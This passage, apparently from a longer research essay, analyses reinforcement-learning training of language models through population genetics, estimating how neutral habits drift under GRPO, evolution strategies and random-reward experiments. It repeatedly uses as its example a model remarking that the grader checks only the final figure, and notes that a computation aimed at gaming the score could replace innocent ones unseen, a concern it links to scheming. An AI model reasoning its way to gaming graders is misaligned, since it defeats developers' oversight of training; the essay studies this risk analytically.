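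The same version shows how shared parameters can alter an internal computation. Soubki and colleagues used the Price equation to divide each feature's change into two parts. One part comes from the model writing different text, and the other from the altered weights giving a different score to the same text. For one feature that correlated with success, the change in text raised the average score by about 0.10 in each of the three runs, but the change in weights lowered it by about 0.15, so the score fell even though the model was writing more of the text that activates the feature. Across the five features associated with correct answers, the average size of the part due to altered weights was 55% of the average total change, compared with 2% for those associated with wrong answers. However, the network may have started to represent the same concept by a slightly different pattern, which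 a fixed measure would record as a fall.

### Are parameters tied together tightly enough?

One forum objection to the whole comparison is that genetic variants are linked much more tightly than a network's parameters. Chromosomes pass on long stretches of DNA together. On this view, groups of weights that move together are probably rare and short-lived.

The objection has some merit. Two random directions in a space with a billion dimensions have a cosine similarity of about 0.00003, so unrelated behaviours should hardly affect each other. *TraPO* similarly treats the gradients of correct and incorrect responses as nearly orthogonal (their inner products are close to zero). Links between behaviours can also be temporary. In the experiment on features that trained only the later layers, most of the change happened within the first three to five updates, while the model's accuracy on training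 problems kept improving after that.

But gradients in a trained network don't point in random directions, as Tomihari's similarities and the goblins indicate. Sites on DNA aren't linked very tightly either. In the earlier example of a sweep, a neutral site 100,000 bases from the mutation lost only 6% of its diversity. Weights have no equivalent of distance along DNA, and a single weight can contribute to behaviours that look unrelated.

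Loose ties between computations also matter less than the objection implies. Training can adjust u, v and w separately, so it could raise the use of the method without the remark by lowering v as w goes up. But there is no pressure towards this when the remark doesn't affect reward. Soubki and colleagues suggest subtracting a penalty from the reward for responses that show an unwanted trait. This would create that pressure if the developer knows about the trait and can measure it.

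## The view that training is too unlike evolution for the comparison

Training differs from evolution in several ways, including the weak binding between parameters. A sceptic can accept every theorem in population genetics and still doubt that any of them apply to a model, which has no parents or offspring. Some of these differences matter much more than others for what happens to a neutral remark during training.

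### A single set of weights

Evolution works on a population of competing organisms, while policy-gradient training adjusts a single model. One forum commenter writes that gradient descent has no pool of candidates, no acceptance or rejection, and no real competition.

The usual reply is that the population consists of behaviours, so a remark that appears in 25% of rollouts has a frequency of 25%. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar take this view, and their equations track the probabilities of responses instead of modelling the weights directly.

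This shows that the frequency exists, but not that it changes the way a gene frequency does. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar get from the distribution back to a model by giving every response its own logit, so that training can reach any distribution. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^470 possible responses of 100 tokens, and no model has anywhere near that many weights. A real update can't change the probability of one response without changing others. *Rate or Fate?* makes a more guarded claim, that the equivalence with genetic drift holds if GRPO's average behaviour is viewed as an analogue of natural selection.

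Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, offers a different reply. Frank starts with a population of parameter settings, each with its own frequency, and uses the Price equation to write the change in the average setting as

Δθ = Mf + b + ξ

Here f is the slope of performance with respect to the parameters, M determines how far the parameters move in response, b covers effects such as momentum, and ξ is noise with a mean of zero. In natural selection, M is the covariance matrix of the traits in the population, so a trait that doesn't vary can't respond. As the population narrows to a single point, the slopes become ordinary gradients and M becomes some other rescaling, such as a learning rate. The same formula then describes an update to one set of weights. Frank adds that small batches make gradient descent more like a population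 method, because noise moves the weights through many settings over time.

But the formula also covers Newton's method, Bayesian updating and the Adam optimiser, and Frank presents it as a way of writing down change rather than a hypothesis about it. Because it fits nearly every learning algorithm, we can't use it to work out how fast a neutral remark drifts in one of them. The speed depends on the variance of ξ, which the formula doesn't specify.

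### Breeding dogs

A widely read forum post compares reinforcement learning to asking a hundred dogs to sit, breeding the ones that do and killing the rest. Eventually the dogs sit on command, even though no dog was ever given a reward. The post was meant to correct the idea that a model receives reward and wants more of it. In the simplest policy-gradient methods, the model never observes the reward, which only determines how the algorithm changes the weights.

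Some readers objected that a breeder doesn't need to know how a dog's brain produces sitting, whereas gradient descent uses the relationship between each weight and the result. One commenter suggested replacing the breeding analogy with one in which a trainer asks a single dog to sit, monitors its brain, alters the brain in a way that should make sitting more likely, erases the dog's memory and starts again.

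The replacement analogy is closer to how training works, but it assumes the trainer knows too much. The policy gradient doesn't identify which part of a rollout earned the reward. Similarly, the surgeon would know how to make the dog's whole performance more likely, but not which part of it was the sitting. If the dog also wagged its tail, the operation would make wagging more likely too.

Updates are directed, unlike mutations, but that difference doesn't prevent training from reinforcing incidental computations. The variation that training works on also depends partly on chance. Pretraining makes a model's rollouts far better than random guesses, but chance determines which rollouts in a group include the remark.

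For a neutral habit, breeding and surgery differ mainly in speed. Suppose a quarter of the dogs wag their tails, wagging has nothing to do with sitting, and fifty dogs sit. If the next generation wags as often as those fifty, the frequency typically changes by 6 percentage points. Suppose instead that the trainer has one dog and moves its habits 1% of the way towards what it did in fifty successful attempts. The typical change is 0.06 points. The average change is zero in both cases. By the formula for PBIL, the simple search algorithm discussed earlier, the effective population size is 50 for breeding and 500,000 for surgery.

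Another objection in the same discussion is that "selection" suggests picking the best of all possible models, when training can reach only models near the current one. A model that would earn a very high reward may be surrounded by poor ones, so that training has no path to it. The warning is fair, but evolution has the same limitation because it also works through small variations.

### When mutation and selection match gradient descent

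There are precise conditions under which mutation and selection do amount to gradient descent. Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, consider a single network that changes by trial and error. At each step, they add an independent random number with mean zero and variance σ² to every weight. If the loss (the error that training tries to reduce) changes by ΔU, they accept the mutation with probability

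min(1, e^(−βΔU))

and otherwise restore the old weights. A mutation that doesn't increase the loss is always accepted, and a larger β makes the test stricter for the rest. When σ is small, the weights x follow

dx/dt = −(βσ²/2) ∇U + random noise of variance σ²

This process, averaged over many runs, is gradient descent with a learning rate of βσ²/2. The proof doesn't require a population of networks, which weakens the objection that training has only one network.

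Whitelam and colleagues checked the result by training networks to reproduce a sine wave. In a network with 7,489 parameters, the average of many mutated copies was almost identical to the network that gradient descent produced, while the individual copies scattered around it. In a smaller network with a looser acceptance test, individual runs followed paths that looked little like gradient descent.

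Only some of the conditions hold in policy-gradient training.

| Condition in the proof | Policy-gradient training |
|---|---|
| Each change to the weights is small | Usually holds, because learning rates are low |
| There is one network, which exchanges nothing with others | Holds |
| The loss is a fixed function of the weights | Fails for individual updates, which estimate the expected reward from a few rollouts |
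| Noise affects each weight independently | Fails, because the same rollouts determine the noise in all the weights |

The last failure matters most here. Under mutation and selection, a weight with no effect on the loss still changes at random with every accepted mutation, and after 10,000 of them it has typically moved by 100σ. A policy gradient moves a weight only if the weight affects the probability of the sampled text, and under GRPO it moves no weights when all the rollouts in each group earn the same reward.

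Two processes can therefore have the same expected path but very different amounts of drift, so the proof that the averages agree does not help predict what happens to a neutral remark in a single run.

### Computations without clear boundaries

A fly's chromosome in Buri's experiment carried either bw or bw75. But a computation in a network may be spread over thousands of weights, overlap with other computations, and be present by degrees. If a thought about the grader can be half present, it isn't clear what its frequency would mean.

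Counting behaviours in sampled text avoids this problem. A person or program reads the rollouts and records which ones contain the remark, much as ModeBench uses a program to identify solutions. The definition of the remark can be somewhat arbitrary, because the theory of neutral variants applies to any division of responses into two groups, as long as the definition stays the same throughout training and both groups earn equal rewards.

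The theory doesn't even need sharp categories. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar use a score k(i, j) for how similar responses i and j are, and average it over pairs of sampled responses:

Q = Σ k(i, j) p_i p_j

Suppose k is 1 for identical responses and lower for others. If k is 0 for every pair of different responses, 1 − Q is the expected heterozygosity. If k can take intermediate values, 1 − Q measures how different two responses are on average. Drift reduces 1 − Q at the same rate in both cases. Two copies picked at random with replacement from a new Wright-Fisher generation of N are the same copy with probability 1/N, which gives a similarity of 1. Otherwise they are two independent draws from the previous generation, with an average similarity of Q. The expected value of 1 − Q therefore shrinks by a fraction 1/N each generation.

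Counting how often the remark appears doesn't show which computation produced it. A model might first write the remark because it imitates advice about exams, and later because it is working out how to get a high score. The remark's frequency could stay at 25% while the second computation replaced the first, and that replacement is what matters to anyone worried about scheming. Counting text also misses any computation that leaves no sign in the text, so the sceptic's objection seems to me only partly answered.

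### Lost behaviours that return

Once a Wright-Fisher population has no copies of a variant, only mutation or migration can bring it back. A language model's behaviour, however, may become too rare to appear in any rollout on one prompt and then become common there again, because training on other prompts changes the same weights and strengthens it. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar point out that methods such as changing how one samples from the model can't recover strategies whose probabilities have vanished. Further training on other prompts might still recover them.

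Genetic theory can account for some departures from pure drift by adding mutation. *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* measured these departures in networks retrained on their own output. Two networks that generated sequences gave some probability to items they had never seen, so they lost diversity more slowly than drift predicts. Adding a mutation rate to the Wright-Fisher model reproduced this slower loss. An image generator concentrated on its most common outputs and lost diversity faster than drift predicts, so the direction of the correction depends on the network.

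Even a small flow of returning variants can prevent fixation. Suppose each generation learns from a large sample of its parent's output plus m fresh examples from a source that never changes. Diversity then settles at about

2m/(2m + 1)

of the source's diversity. One fresh example per generation preserves two thirds of it and ten preserve 95%, however large the inherited sample is.

Training also changes the model's behaviour on the other prompts in the run, so they are not an unchanging source. Because the same weights produce the behaviour on every prompt, a loss can spread between prompts as easily as a recovery. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) gives an extreme example from simulations of reinforcement learning without labelled answers, in which a shared parameter links the problems. In the collapsed state, the policy gives the same answer to every problem, and with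 four possible answers its accuracy falls to 25%. The cause there is self-reinforcement rather than neutral drift, but in either case, once the model has lost a behaviour on every prompt, training on one prompt cannot restore it on another.

### Text copied from text

The genetic model fits much more directly when models learn from text that earlier models wrote. *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* analyses a corpus of M words. In each round, a simple model learns the word frequencies, and words drawn from that model replace a randomly chosen fraction c of the corpus.

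The sceptic's objections don't apply to this process, because the corpus is a real population of words, new words are copies of old ones, each word has clear boundaries, and a lost word can't return.

Two kinds of chance change a word's frequency p: which old words survive, and which new words the model draws. For a large corpus, their variances are

c(1−c) p(1−p)/M and c p(1−p)/M

Adding them and dividing p(1−p) by the total gives the effective population size:

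N_e = M / [c(2−c)]

The paper's own formula gives half this value because it counts individuals with two gene copies each. If c = 1, N_e is M, as in the Wright-Fisher model. If c = 0.25, N_e is about 2.3M, so drift is slower per round. But writing a corpus's worth of new text then takes four rounds, which together produce more drift than one round of full replacement. Whatever the value of c, a word's chance of eventually taking over the corpus equals its current frequency.

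The paper also applies the process to Conan Doyle's fiction, about four million words, using a model that predicts each word from the previous two. After twelve rounds of full replacement, 47% of the distinct words survived, but only 21% of the distinct three-word sequences did. Even where the genetic model fits well, the amount of loss depends on whether one counts words or three-word sequences.

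Something like this happens when developers train a new model on an older model's rollouts, as OpenAI did with the data that contained goblins, but it does not happen within an ordinary policy-gradient run.

### What the analogy can and can't supply

The text corpus also shows why nobody can simply look up the effective population size of a training run in a genetics textbook. The paper's main theorem uses a slightly different process, in which the retained text keeps exactly the old word frequencies and each round draws M new words instead of cM. The effective population size is then

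N_e = M/c²

This is PBIL's formula, with c as the learning rate. For c = 0.25 it gives 16M instead of 2.3M, and for c = 0.01 it gives 10,000M instead of about 50M. Both processes mix old text with new, and both have an expected change of zero. Policy-gradient training is more like the second process, because the weights carry the old probabilities forward without resampling them. But its updates also depend on advantages and shared parameters, which neither process includes.

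The comparison with genetics is useful because it suggests dividing p(1−p) by the variance of one update and comparing the result with the number of updates in the run. But both the variance and the evidence that the expected change is zero have to come from the training algorithm itself.

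## How large the effective population size of a training run is

If the frequency of a neutral remark changes only by chance, how far it drifts depends on the size of the random steps. A training run's effective population size, N_e, follows from the variance of one update and is usually very different from the number of rollouts in a batch.

### The variance of one update

Suppose the remark has its own log-odds, z, and appears in each of B independent rollouts with probability p. Averaged over the batch, the update is

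Δz = (η/B) Σ A_i (y_i − p)

where η is the step size in log-odds, the part that α played in the earlier toy examples. Each y_i − p has a mean of zero and a variance of p(1−p). Because the remark is neutral, the A_i act as fixed weights in a sum of independent terms. If σ is the standard deviation of the advantages, their squares add up to Bσ², and

variance of Δz = η²σ²p(1−p)/B

Under GRPO, σ is 1 when every group contains both right and wrong answers.

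The definition of N_e uses the frequency p, not the log-odds. Converting from z to p multiplies the variance by [p(1−p)]²:

variance of Δp ≈ η²σ²[p(1−p)]³/B

Dividing p(1−p) by this variance gives

N_e = B / (η²σ²[p(1−p)]²)

With a natural gradient, the conversion factor cancels and N_e is B/(η²σ²) at every frequency, which has the same form as PBIL's formula. *Rate or Fate?* mixes the two cases. Its expected change has the factor [p(1−p)]² of an ordinary gradient, but its noise variance is proportional to p(1−p), as with a natural gradient. For a behaviour at 1% frequency, this mix overstates the variance from drift by a factor of about 10,000.

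The table uses B = 512, η = 0.1 and σ = 1. The last column gives the number of updates after which z would typically have moved by 1 if the noise stayed at its initial strength.

| Frequency of the remark | N_e, ordinary gradient | N_e, natural gradient | Updates for z to move by 1 (ordinary gradient) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 819,000 | 51,200 | 205,000 |
| 10% | 6.3 million | 51,200 | 569,000 |
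| 1% | 522 million | 51,200 | 5.2 million |
| 0.1% | 51 billion | 51,200 | 51 million |

At 50%, N_e differs by a factor of 16 between the two kinds of gradient only because a natural gradient takes a step in log-odds four times as large for the same η. The real difference, shown in the lower rows, is that N_e under an ordinary gradient grows without limit as the remark becomes very rare or nearly universal.

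### Near the edges

The average change in z is exactly zero, but the average change in p is about

½η²σ²[p(1−p)]²(1−2p)/B

This is positive when p is below one half and negative when p is above it, because the curve that converts log-odds, z, into probabilities, p, bends. When p is small, a rise in z adds more to p than an equal fall removes.

With a natural gradient, p rather than z has an average change of zero. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar give the corresponding equation for the log-ratio of two responses. With only two variants and noise of strength γ, it reduces to an expected change in z of γ(2p−1)/(2p(1−p)). This term pushes z away from zero and grows without limit as p approaches 0 or 1, which is how p can reach either value and stay there, as in the Wright-Fisher model.

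An ordinary gradient has no such push, and in this idealised model the remark never fixes. Its log-odds are a running total of bounded steps that average zero. By a standard theorem, such a total either converges to a finite value or swings arbitrarily far in both directions. This one can't converge, because the updates at any finite value still have a fixed, nonzero variance. So however rare the remark becomes, its probability eventually returns to one half.

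A remark's frequency is near 0 or 1 most of the time, and it can stay there for a very long time, though not permanently. When no rollout in a batch contains the remark, z doesn't change, because GRPO's advantages add up to zero and the −p terms cancel. A remark at 0.01% appears in only about one in twenty batches of 512 rollouts, so its frequency stays the same in the rest.

This also changes the long-run odds. A neutral gene variant that starts at 25% becomes fixed in a quarter of populations. By contrast, a remark that starts at 25% and drifts indefinitely will eventually reach 50%, and from there it is equally likely to rise or fall. Late enough in training, it would be almost universal in half of all runs and almost absent in the other half. No actual run lasts that long, and the argument assumes that prompts with mixed rewards never run out. Once they run out, the noise stops and the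 remark stays at its current frequency.

### Two runs of a thousand updates

While p stays near one half, the variances of successive updates simply add up, so after T updates the typical spread in log-odds is

ησ√(T/4B)

With T = 1,000, σ = 1, B = 512 and η = 0.1, the spread is about 0.07, so a remark that started in 50% of rollouts would typically end between 48% and 52%. N_e is about 819,000 for these values, so a thousand updates are a tiny fraction of the time drift would need.

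With B = 8 and η = 1, the formula gives a spread of about 5.6, which would take the remark to 99.6% or 0.4%. This is a rough extrapolation, because the noise weakens as p moves away from one half. Allowing for that reduces the typical distance to between 3 and 4, or a final frequency of roughly 95 to 98% in the runs where the remark gains. N_e starts at only 128, and by the end drift has typically brought the remark close to fixation or loss.

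The two runs differ by a factor of 64 in batch size and a factor of 10 in step size. Because the variance depends on η², the step size accounts for slightly more of the difference.

### When selection outweighs drift

Now suppose the remark isn't quite neutral, and rollouts that contain it have a mean advantage higher by s. Over T updates, selection moves z by ηsp(1−p)T, while drift typically moves it by ησ√(p(1−p)T/B). The two are equal when

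s = σ / √(p(1−p)BT)

At p = 1/2, the threshold is 0.0028σ in the run with 512 rollouts per update and 0.022σ in the run with 8. If the model solves 75% of problems, these thresholds correspond to differences in success rate of 0.12 percentage points and about one percentage point.

The threshold is the standard error of the difference in average advantage between rollouts with and without the remark, calculated from all BT rollouts. Roughly, a remark is effectively neutral over a run if a statistician with every rollout couldn't tell that it mattered.

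The 1/N_e threshold in nearly neutral theory assumes that drift has time to fix or eliminate a variant. Most training runs stop much earlier, so their length sets the threshold instead of N_e. If the first run had used a natural gradient and continued for 51,200 updates, a number equal to its N_e, the threshold would have fallen to about 0.0004, within a factor of two of the η/B that the genetic rule suggests.

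The step size η doesn't appear in the threshold, since a lower η weakens selection and drift equally over a fixed number of updates. A lower η still favours selection if training continues until the model has learned the same amount, because that takes more updates and therefore more rollouts. Selection above the threshold can still have little effect. In the first run, a remark with s = 0.003 ends up about 0.07 higher in log-odds, which nobody would notice. To gain a whole unit in a thousand updates, it would need s of at least 0.04.

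### Measuring η

With plain gradient descent, η in these formulas would be the optimiser's learning rate times the squared length of the gradient of z, and that length depends on the remark and on the model. The learning rate should therefore not be used in place of η, whatever the optimiser. R1-Zero's learning rate of 0.000003, for example, multiplies a gradient spread over billions of weights.

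Adam complicates this further because it divides each weight's gradient by the gradient's recent typical size. Where the gradient is mostly noise, a larger batch makes it smaller and Adam scales it back up, so quadrupling the batch at the same learning rate may hardly reduce the drift in one update. In the formula for N_e, this would appear as an increase in η that offsets the increase in B.

A researcher could avoid the problem by measuring drift directly. They would compute a separate update from each of perhaps 50 independent batches, apply each one to the same checkpoint, record the remark's log-odds, and then discard the update. The variance among the 50 values estimates the one-step variance for any optimiser. Comparing their average with the checkpoint's original log-odds indicates whether the expected change is zero.

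The speed of ordinary learning gives a cruder estimate. Integrating the expected change shows that ηsT has to reach about 25 for a behaviour to go from 50% to 95%. If training does this to a behaviour with s = 0.2 in 1,000 updates, η is about 0.12, close to the value in the first worked run. Substituting that amount of learning into the formula for the spread, with σ = 1, gives

spread ≈ 62/√(BT)

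For a given amount of useful learning, drift depends only on the total number of rollouts. With 512,000 rollouts the spread is 0.09, and it reaches 1 only if the run has fewer than about 4,000.

A larger batch reduces drift only if the step size η doesn't rise in proportion. *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) finds that developers can change either the number of prompts or the group size and keep learning per rollout approximately the same by retuning the other settings. A developer who doubles the batch, doubles η and halves the number of updates gets the same learning and the same drift from the same number of rollouts.

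### Published batch sizes

Recent runs mostly use batches of hundreds or thousands of rollouts. R1-Zero used 512. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026), which trains models to rank their answers by confidence, used 1,536 by default (48 prompts with 32 rollouts each). *IsoCompute Playbook* (2026) studies how best to divide a fixed batch of 8,192 rollouts between prompts and rollouts per prompt. The table applies the formulas to these three batch sizes, assuming 1,000 updates, η = 0.1, σ = 1 and p = 1/2.

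| Batch | Rollouts per update | Spread in log-odds | Selection threshold (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 512 | 0.070 | 0.0028 |
| Selective Prediction | 1,536 | 0.040 | 0.0016 |
| IsoCompute Playbook | 8,192 | 0.017 | 0.0007 |

Over all 10,400 steps of R1-Zero's training, the threshold falls to 0.0009 and the spread rises to 2.25η. Drift could therefore have moved a neutral remark by one unit of log-odds only if the step size η was above about 0.4. At that step size, a behaviour with s = 0.2 would have gone from 50% to 95% in about 300 steps.

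### One remark, many prompts

All these figures assume that every rollout in the batch affects the same log-odds. That may be roughly right for a verbal habit such as "the grader will probably check only the final figure", which can occur in any maths solution. It is wrong for a choice that arises on only one prompt, such as which of two colourings to give for a particular graph, because the model learns about that choice only from the G rollouts it produces each time the prompt comes up.

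The runs by d'Aliberti and colleagues made eight passes through 384 problems, with 16 rollouts per problem in each pass. A habit common to all the problems therefore gets 49,152 rollouts, and its threshold at p = 1/2 is 0.009σ. A choice that arises on only one problem gets 128 rollouts, and its threshold is 0.18σ. If the model solves that problem half the time, one option would have to raise the success rate by about 9 percentage points before selection outweighed drift.

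Drift can therefore change a habit considerably within one problem, but it has much less effect on habits common to all the problems. For noise alone to move a common habit by 3 units of log-odds, the steps would have to be so large that any habit with s of about 0.02 would go from 50% to 95% in the same run. Differences that small must be common among real habits. The loss of variety on ModeBench involved habits that carry over between problems, so selection or self-reinforcement explains it better than neutral drift does, at least where most groups had mixed rewards.

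A real remark probably lies somewhere between these two cases, because shared weights pass on part of the credit from one prompt to another.

### Rollouts that add little

The B in the formulas counts independent rollouts with nonzero advantages, and the size printed in a paper can be much larger than that.

Groups with equal rewards are the most obvious reason the effective population size is smaller than the number of rollouts. Kim, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts*, point out that standard methods spend many rollouts on prompts where nearly all attempts get the same reward. If only half of the groups have mixed rewards and the algorithm still averages over the whole batch, the variance from drift halves, so drift's typical movement falls by 29%. The expected change from selection falls by 50%, so selection becomes weaker relative to drift. On ModeBench's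 Python problems, where 1.5% of a small model's groups had mixed rewards, the effective number of rollouts falls from 49,152 to about 740. The threshold for a shared habit, measured within the mixed groups, rises from 0.009 to 0.07.

Kim and colleagues' remedy is to run a few rollouts on each prompt first, then use the rest on prompts whose rewards vary. Another is to use larger groups. BroRL, a method discussed in *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?*, raises the number of rollouts per prompt from 16 to 512. For a problem the model solves in 1% of attempts, this would raise the share of groups with mixed rewards from 15% to 99%. At a fixed step size, either remedy strengthens the updates to neutral remarks as well as useful ones, but it strengthens selection more than drift.

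Reusing rollouts also causes overcounting. If an algorithm makes four passes over each batch, a chance association between the remark and success pushes z in the same direction four times. The variance is 16 times that of a single update, compared with 4 times for four fresh batches. A thousand updates from 250 batches of 512 have a threshold of 0.0056, twice that of a thousand updates from fresh batches.

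Splitting a batch is different, because each rollout still counts once. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) describes the default in DAPO, a variant of GRPO, as generating rollouts for 512 prompts and then updating on 32 prompts at a time. B for each update is then a sixteenth of the full batch, but there are 16 times as many updates, so the threshold stays the same. However, the later updates use rollouts from a slightly outdated model. In the paper's tests on a small model, the default setting made performance fall, while generating rollouts for 64 prompts and updating on all 64 at once was stable.

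*Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) proves that when the total number of rollouts is fixed, taking more from each prompt increases the variance of the policy gradient. It confirms this by comparing one rollout from each of B prompts with eight from each of B/8 prompts. This effect does not apply to a strictly neutral remark, because even among rollouts from a single prompt, those that contain it are an independent random selection.

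A remark that helps on some problems and hurts on others can be neutral over all possible problems but under weak selection in a particular run. Suppose it raises the advantage by 0.2 on half of all possible problems and lowers it by 0.2 on the other half. Over a random training set of 384 problems, these effects typically leave an average of about 0.01 in one direction or the other. That is above the threshold of 0.009 in the ModeBench runs, and further passes over the same problems don't reduce it. Every other run on the same problems would push the remark in the same direction.

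The confidence-ranking experiments fit this emphasis on distinct prompts. Halving the rollouts per prompt from 32 to 16 raised the average error measure on unfamiliar tasks from 0.41 to 0.42 (lower is better). Cutting the prompts per update from 48 to 32 raised it from 0.41 to 0.47, although this left more rollouts in the batch than halving the rollouts per prompt did. However, fewer prompts per update also meant more updates on the same data, which may have caused some of the difference.

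### Evolution strategies

One way of training language models does use a population of models. In an evolution strategy, each update starts by making N copies of the model and adding different random noise to all the weights of each copy. The copies attempt the same prompts. The algorithm standardises their average rewards to get a score Z_i for each copy, then moves the original model towards the noise of the better copies and away from the noise of the worse ones:

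Δθ = (α/N) Σ Z_i ε_i

where ε_i is the noise for copy i and α is the step size. The copies then disappear and leave no offspring.

In a direction that doesn't affect reward, the scores are unrelated to the noise, so the weights take a random step with variance α²/N. The number of prompts each copy attempts makes no difference, because standardising gives the scores the same spread however many answers go into them. If g is the gradient of a neutral remark's log-odds, each update changes z with variance

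α²|g|²/N

Unlike the policy-gradient formula, this one has no factor of p(1−p). The noise affects the weights that produce a remark even if no copy makes it, so a computation that never runs in training can still drift.

Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026) measured this random walk in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*. If no direction affects reward, theory predicts that a model with d weights will be at a squared distance of α²Td/N from its starting point after T updates. They used an evolution strategy with N = 30 to train a model with 4 billion weights for 500 updates. The squared distance grew almost linearly to about 36,000, at 96.4% of the predicted rate. A GRPO run with 8 rollouts per prompt reached about 1.1 in 20 steps, so squared distance grew more than a thousand times as fast per step under the evolution strategy.

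Most of this movement has little effect on performance in the task being trained. Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, trained four models with N = 32 and then undid the smallest weight changes. Undoing about 78% of them changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point in every model. It is less clear whether the movement harms performance on other tasks. When Hoy and colleagues trained on four tasks in turn, accuracy on a general-knowledge test fell from 77.5% to 73.8% with the evolution strategy and rose slightly with GRPO. Ba and colleagues found that training mostly preserved performance on other tasks, and suspect that earlier reports of forgetting reflect overfitting to small training sets.

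Ba and colleagues also varied the population size directly. The table gives the smoothed training reward on school maths problems after 300 updates.

| Model size (weights) | N = 8 | N = 16 | N = 32 | N = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 0.442 | 0.494 | 0.525 | 0.529 |
| 1.5 billion | 0.828 | 0.839 | 0.845 | 0.844 |
| 3 billion | 0.890 | 0.900 | 0.900 | 0.903 |

In the smallest model, the runs with N = 8 and N = 16 got worse between updates 100 and 300, while those with larger populations kept improving. Slightly harmful gene variants build up in small populations in a similar way. If random movement reduces reward in proportion to 1/N, the reward shortfall relative to N = 64 should be 2.3 times as large for N = 8 as for N = 16, and it was 2.5 times as large. For N = 32 the shortfall was much smaller than expected from 1/N scaling, though the differences at that size are close to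 the noise.

The larger models needed smaller populations, even though the random walk covers more distance when there are more weights. Ba and colleagues suggest that large models contain more sets of weights that would improve performance on the task, so a few random directions are enough to find one.

The answers can stay varied even when N is small. With N = 32, the evolution strategy kept the randomness of one model's token choices nearly constant, while a GRPO run with the same computing budget and 512 rollouts per batch reduced it substantially. In a model with 3 billion weights, the average chance of solving a problem at least once in 32 attempts rose from 78.6% to 80.4% with the evolution strategy and fell to 77.0% with GRPO.

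## Whether unrewarded variants are neutral: training on random rewards

The drift estimates so far assume that a habit is neutral, meaning that it doesn't affect reward. This is hard to establish for any real habit, but researchers can guarantee it for every habit by rewarding each rollout on a coin flip, regardless of what the model writes.

Random rewards also rule out most rival explanations. Self-reinforcement requires correct answers to receive higher rewards than wrong ones, and a shared weight can make a remark more common only if training is pushing some other behaviour. With coin-flip rewards, every behaviour has an average advantage of zero, so the expected policy gradient is zero for every weight, shared or not. The noise stays at full strength, because only about one group in 33,000 has 16 identical coin flips, which would make all its advantages zero.

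If only drift remains, a habit's average log-odds across many runs with different random seeds should stay constant during training. Individual runs should scatter around that average, and quadrupling the batch size should halve the scatter. If the average does move, the training algorithm itself must be biased.

Most experiments measure accuracy instead of a single habit, which makes them harder to interpret. Random changes to a trained network probably do more harm than good, so a slight average drop in accuracy would still be consistent with drift.

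### A checker that flips coins

*Rate or Fate?* reports an experiment that used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-3B to write Python programs, with eight rollouts per problem and no KL penalty. The researchers corrupted the test results at different rates, trained for 1,410 updates, and measured accuracy on 594 other problems, averaging five runs per setting.

| Correct programs passed | Wrong programs passed | Final accuracy | Change in points |
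|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 20.8% | +8.0 |
| 90% | 20% | 18.6% | +5.8 |
| 50% | 50% | 13.4% | +0.6 |
| 50% | 60% | 0.16% | −12.6 |

The third row, the coin flip, shows a gain of 0.6 points, which is fewer than four problems out of 594. Luck in the sampled answers could move a five-run average by about that much, so the result fits the prediction of no average movement. The last row shows that the setup could detect a small bias, because a checker that slightly favoured wrong programs destroyed the model's accuracy.

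The experiment provides little information about the scatter, because the researchers plot confidence bands but tabulate only averages, and they use only one group size. Response length may not have been strictly neutral, because the training software gives zero reward to any response that hits the length limit.

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of unreliable graders, describes a related experiment with PPO. Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72% on a maths test when the researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of questions, but it did not learn when they reversed them on half. Rewards reversed on half the questions are neutral only on average, since they consistently favour wrong answers on those questions and right answers on the rest.

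### Four algorithms and a two-way choice

Oertell and colleagues compared four algorithms on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a maths model. RLOO is a form of REINFORCE that uses the average reward of the other rollouts as its baseline. REBEL fits the change in the relative probability of two responses to the difference in their rewards, which approximates a natural gradient. Under random rewards, accuracy stayed steady with both, as expected if the average change is zero and the scatter is small.

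Training on random rewards with PPO and GRPO changed accuracy considerably. Under GRPO, accuracy rose on one seed and fell on another, which looks like drift, but two runs are weak evidence. Pure drift would produce one rise and one fall half the time, and a bias as large as the typical scatter between runs would still do so 27% of the time.

A second test by Oertell and colleagues is more informative, although it involves no language model. They trained a policy to choose between two options with equal average rewards. Training with REINFORCE produced no preference, while training with GRPO produced a preference for whichever option had been more likely at the start. Because the average rewards were equal, ordinary self-reinforcement can't explain this preference, so it must come from GRPO itself.

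### Large gains in a Qwen model

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) report the best-known result in *Spurious Rewards*. They also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and no KL penalty. Each step sampled 16 rollouts for each of 64 prompts, then made eight updates using 128 rollouts each. Accuracy on the MATH-500 test started at 49.4%. After 300 steps, it had risen by 29.1 points with correct rewards and by 21.4 points with rewards assigned by coin flip. Randomly rewarding responses with a probability of 70%, 30% or even 0.1% also produced gains of 15 to 20 points, while giving no rewards changed nothing.

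Shao and colleagues point out that if most of the rewarded answers were correct, most of the penalised answers were too, so the correctness of the rewarded answers doesn't explain why random rewards helped.

The most visible change was in a habit called code reasoning, in which the model writes Python as part of its solution without being able to run it. The share of responses with code rose from 65% to as much as 95.6%. Before training, 60.9% of responses with code were right, compared with 28.0% of those without, so the extra code could account for about 10 of the 21.4 points gained. Code was useful on the test but neutral in training, because the coin-flip rewards did not depend on whether a response contained it.

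A bias is a more likely explanation for this rise than drift alone. In another of their experiments, which rewarded responses for containing the word "python", the share with code passed 99% within 20 steps, or 160 updates. Under the GRPO update for a single yes-or-no trait, that speed implies a step size η of about 0.2. At that step size, drift over 300 steps of random rewards would typically change the habit's log-odds by about 0.4, leaving the share with code between 55% and 74%. The observed rise in log-odds was about six times as large. This estimate is rough, because the Adam optimiser may scale the steps differently in the two experiments.

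### How clipping creates a bias

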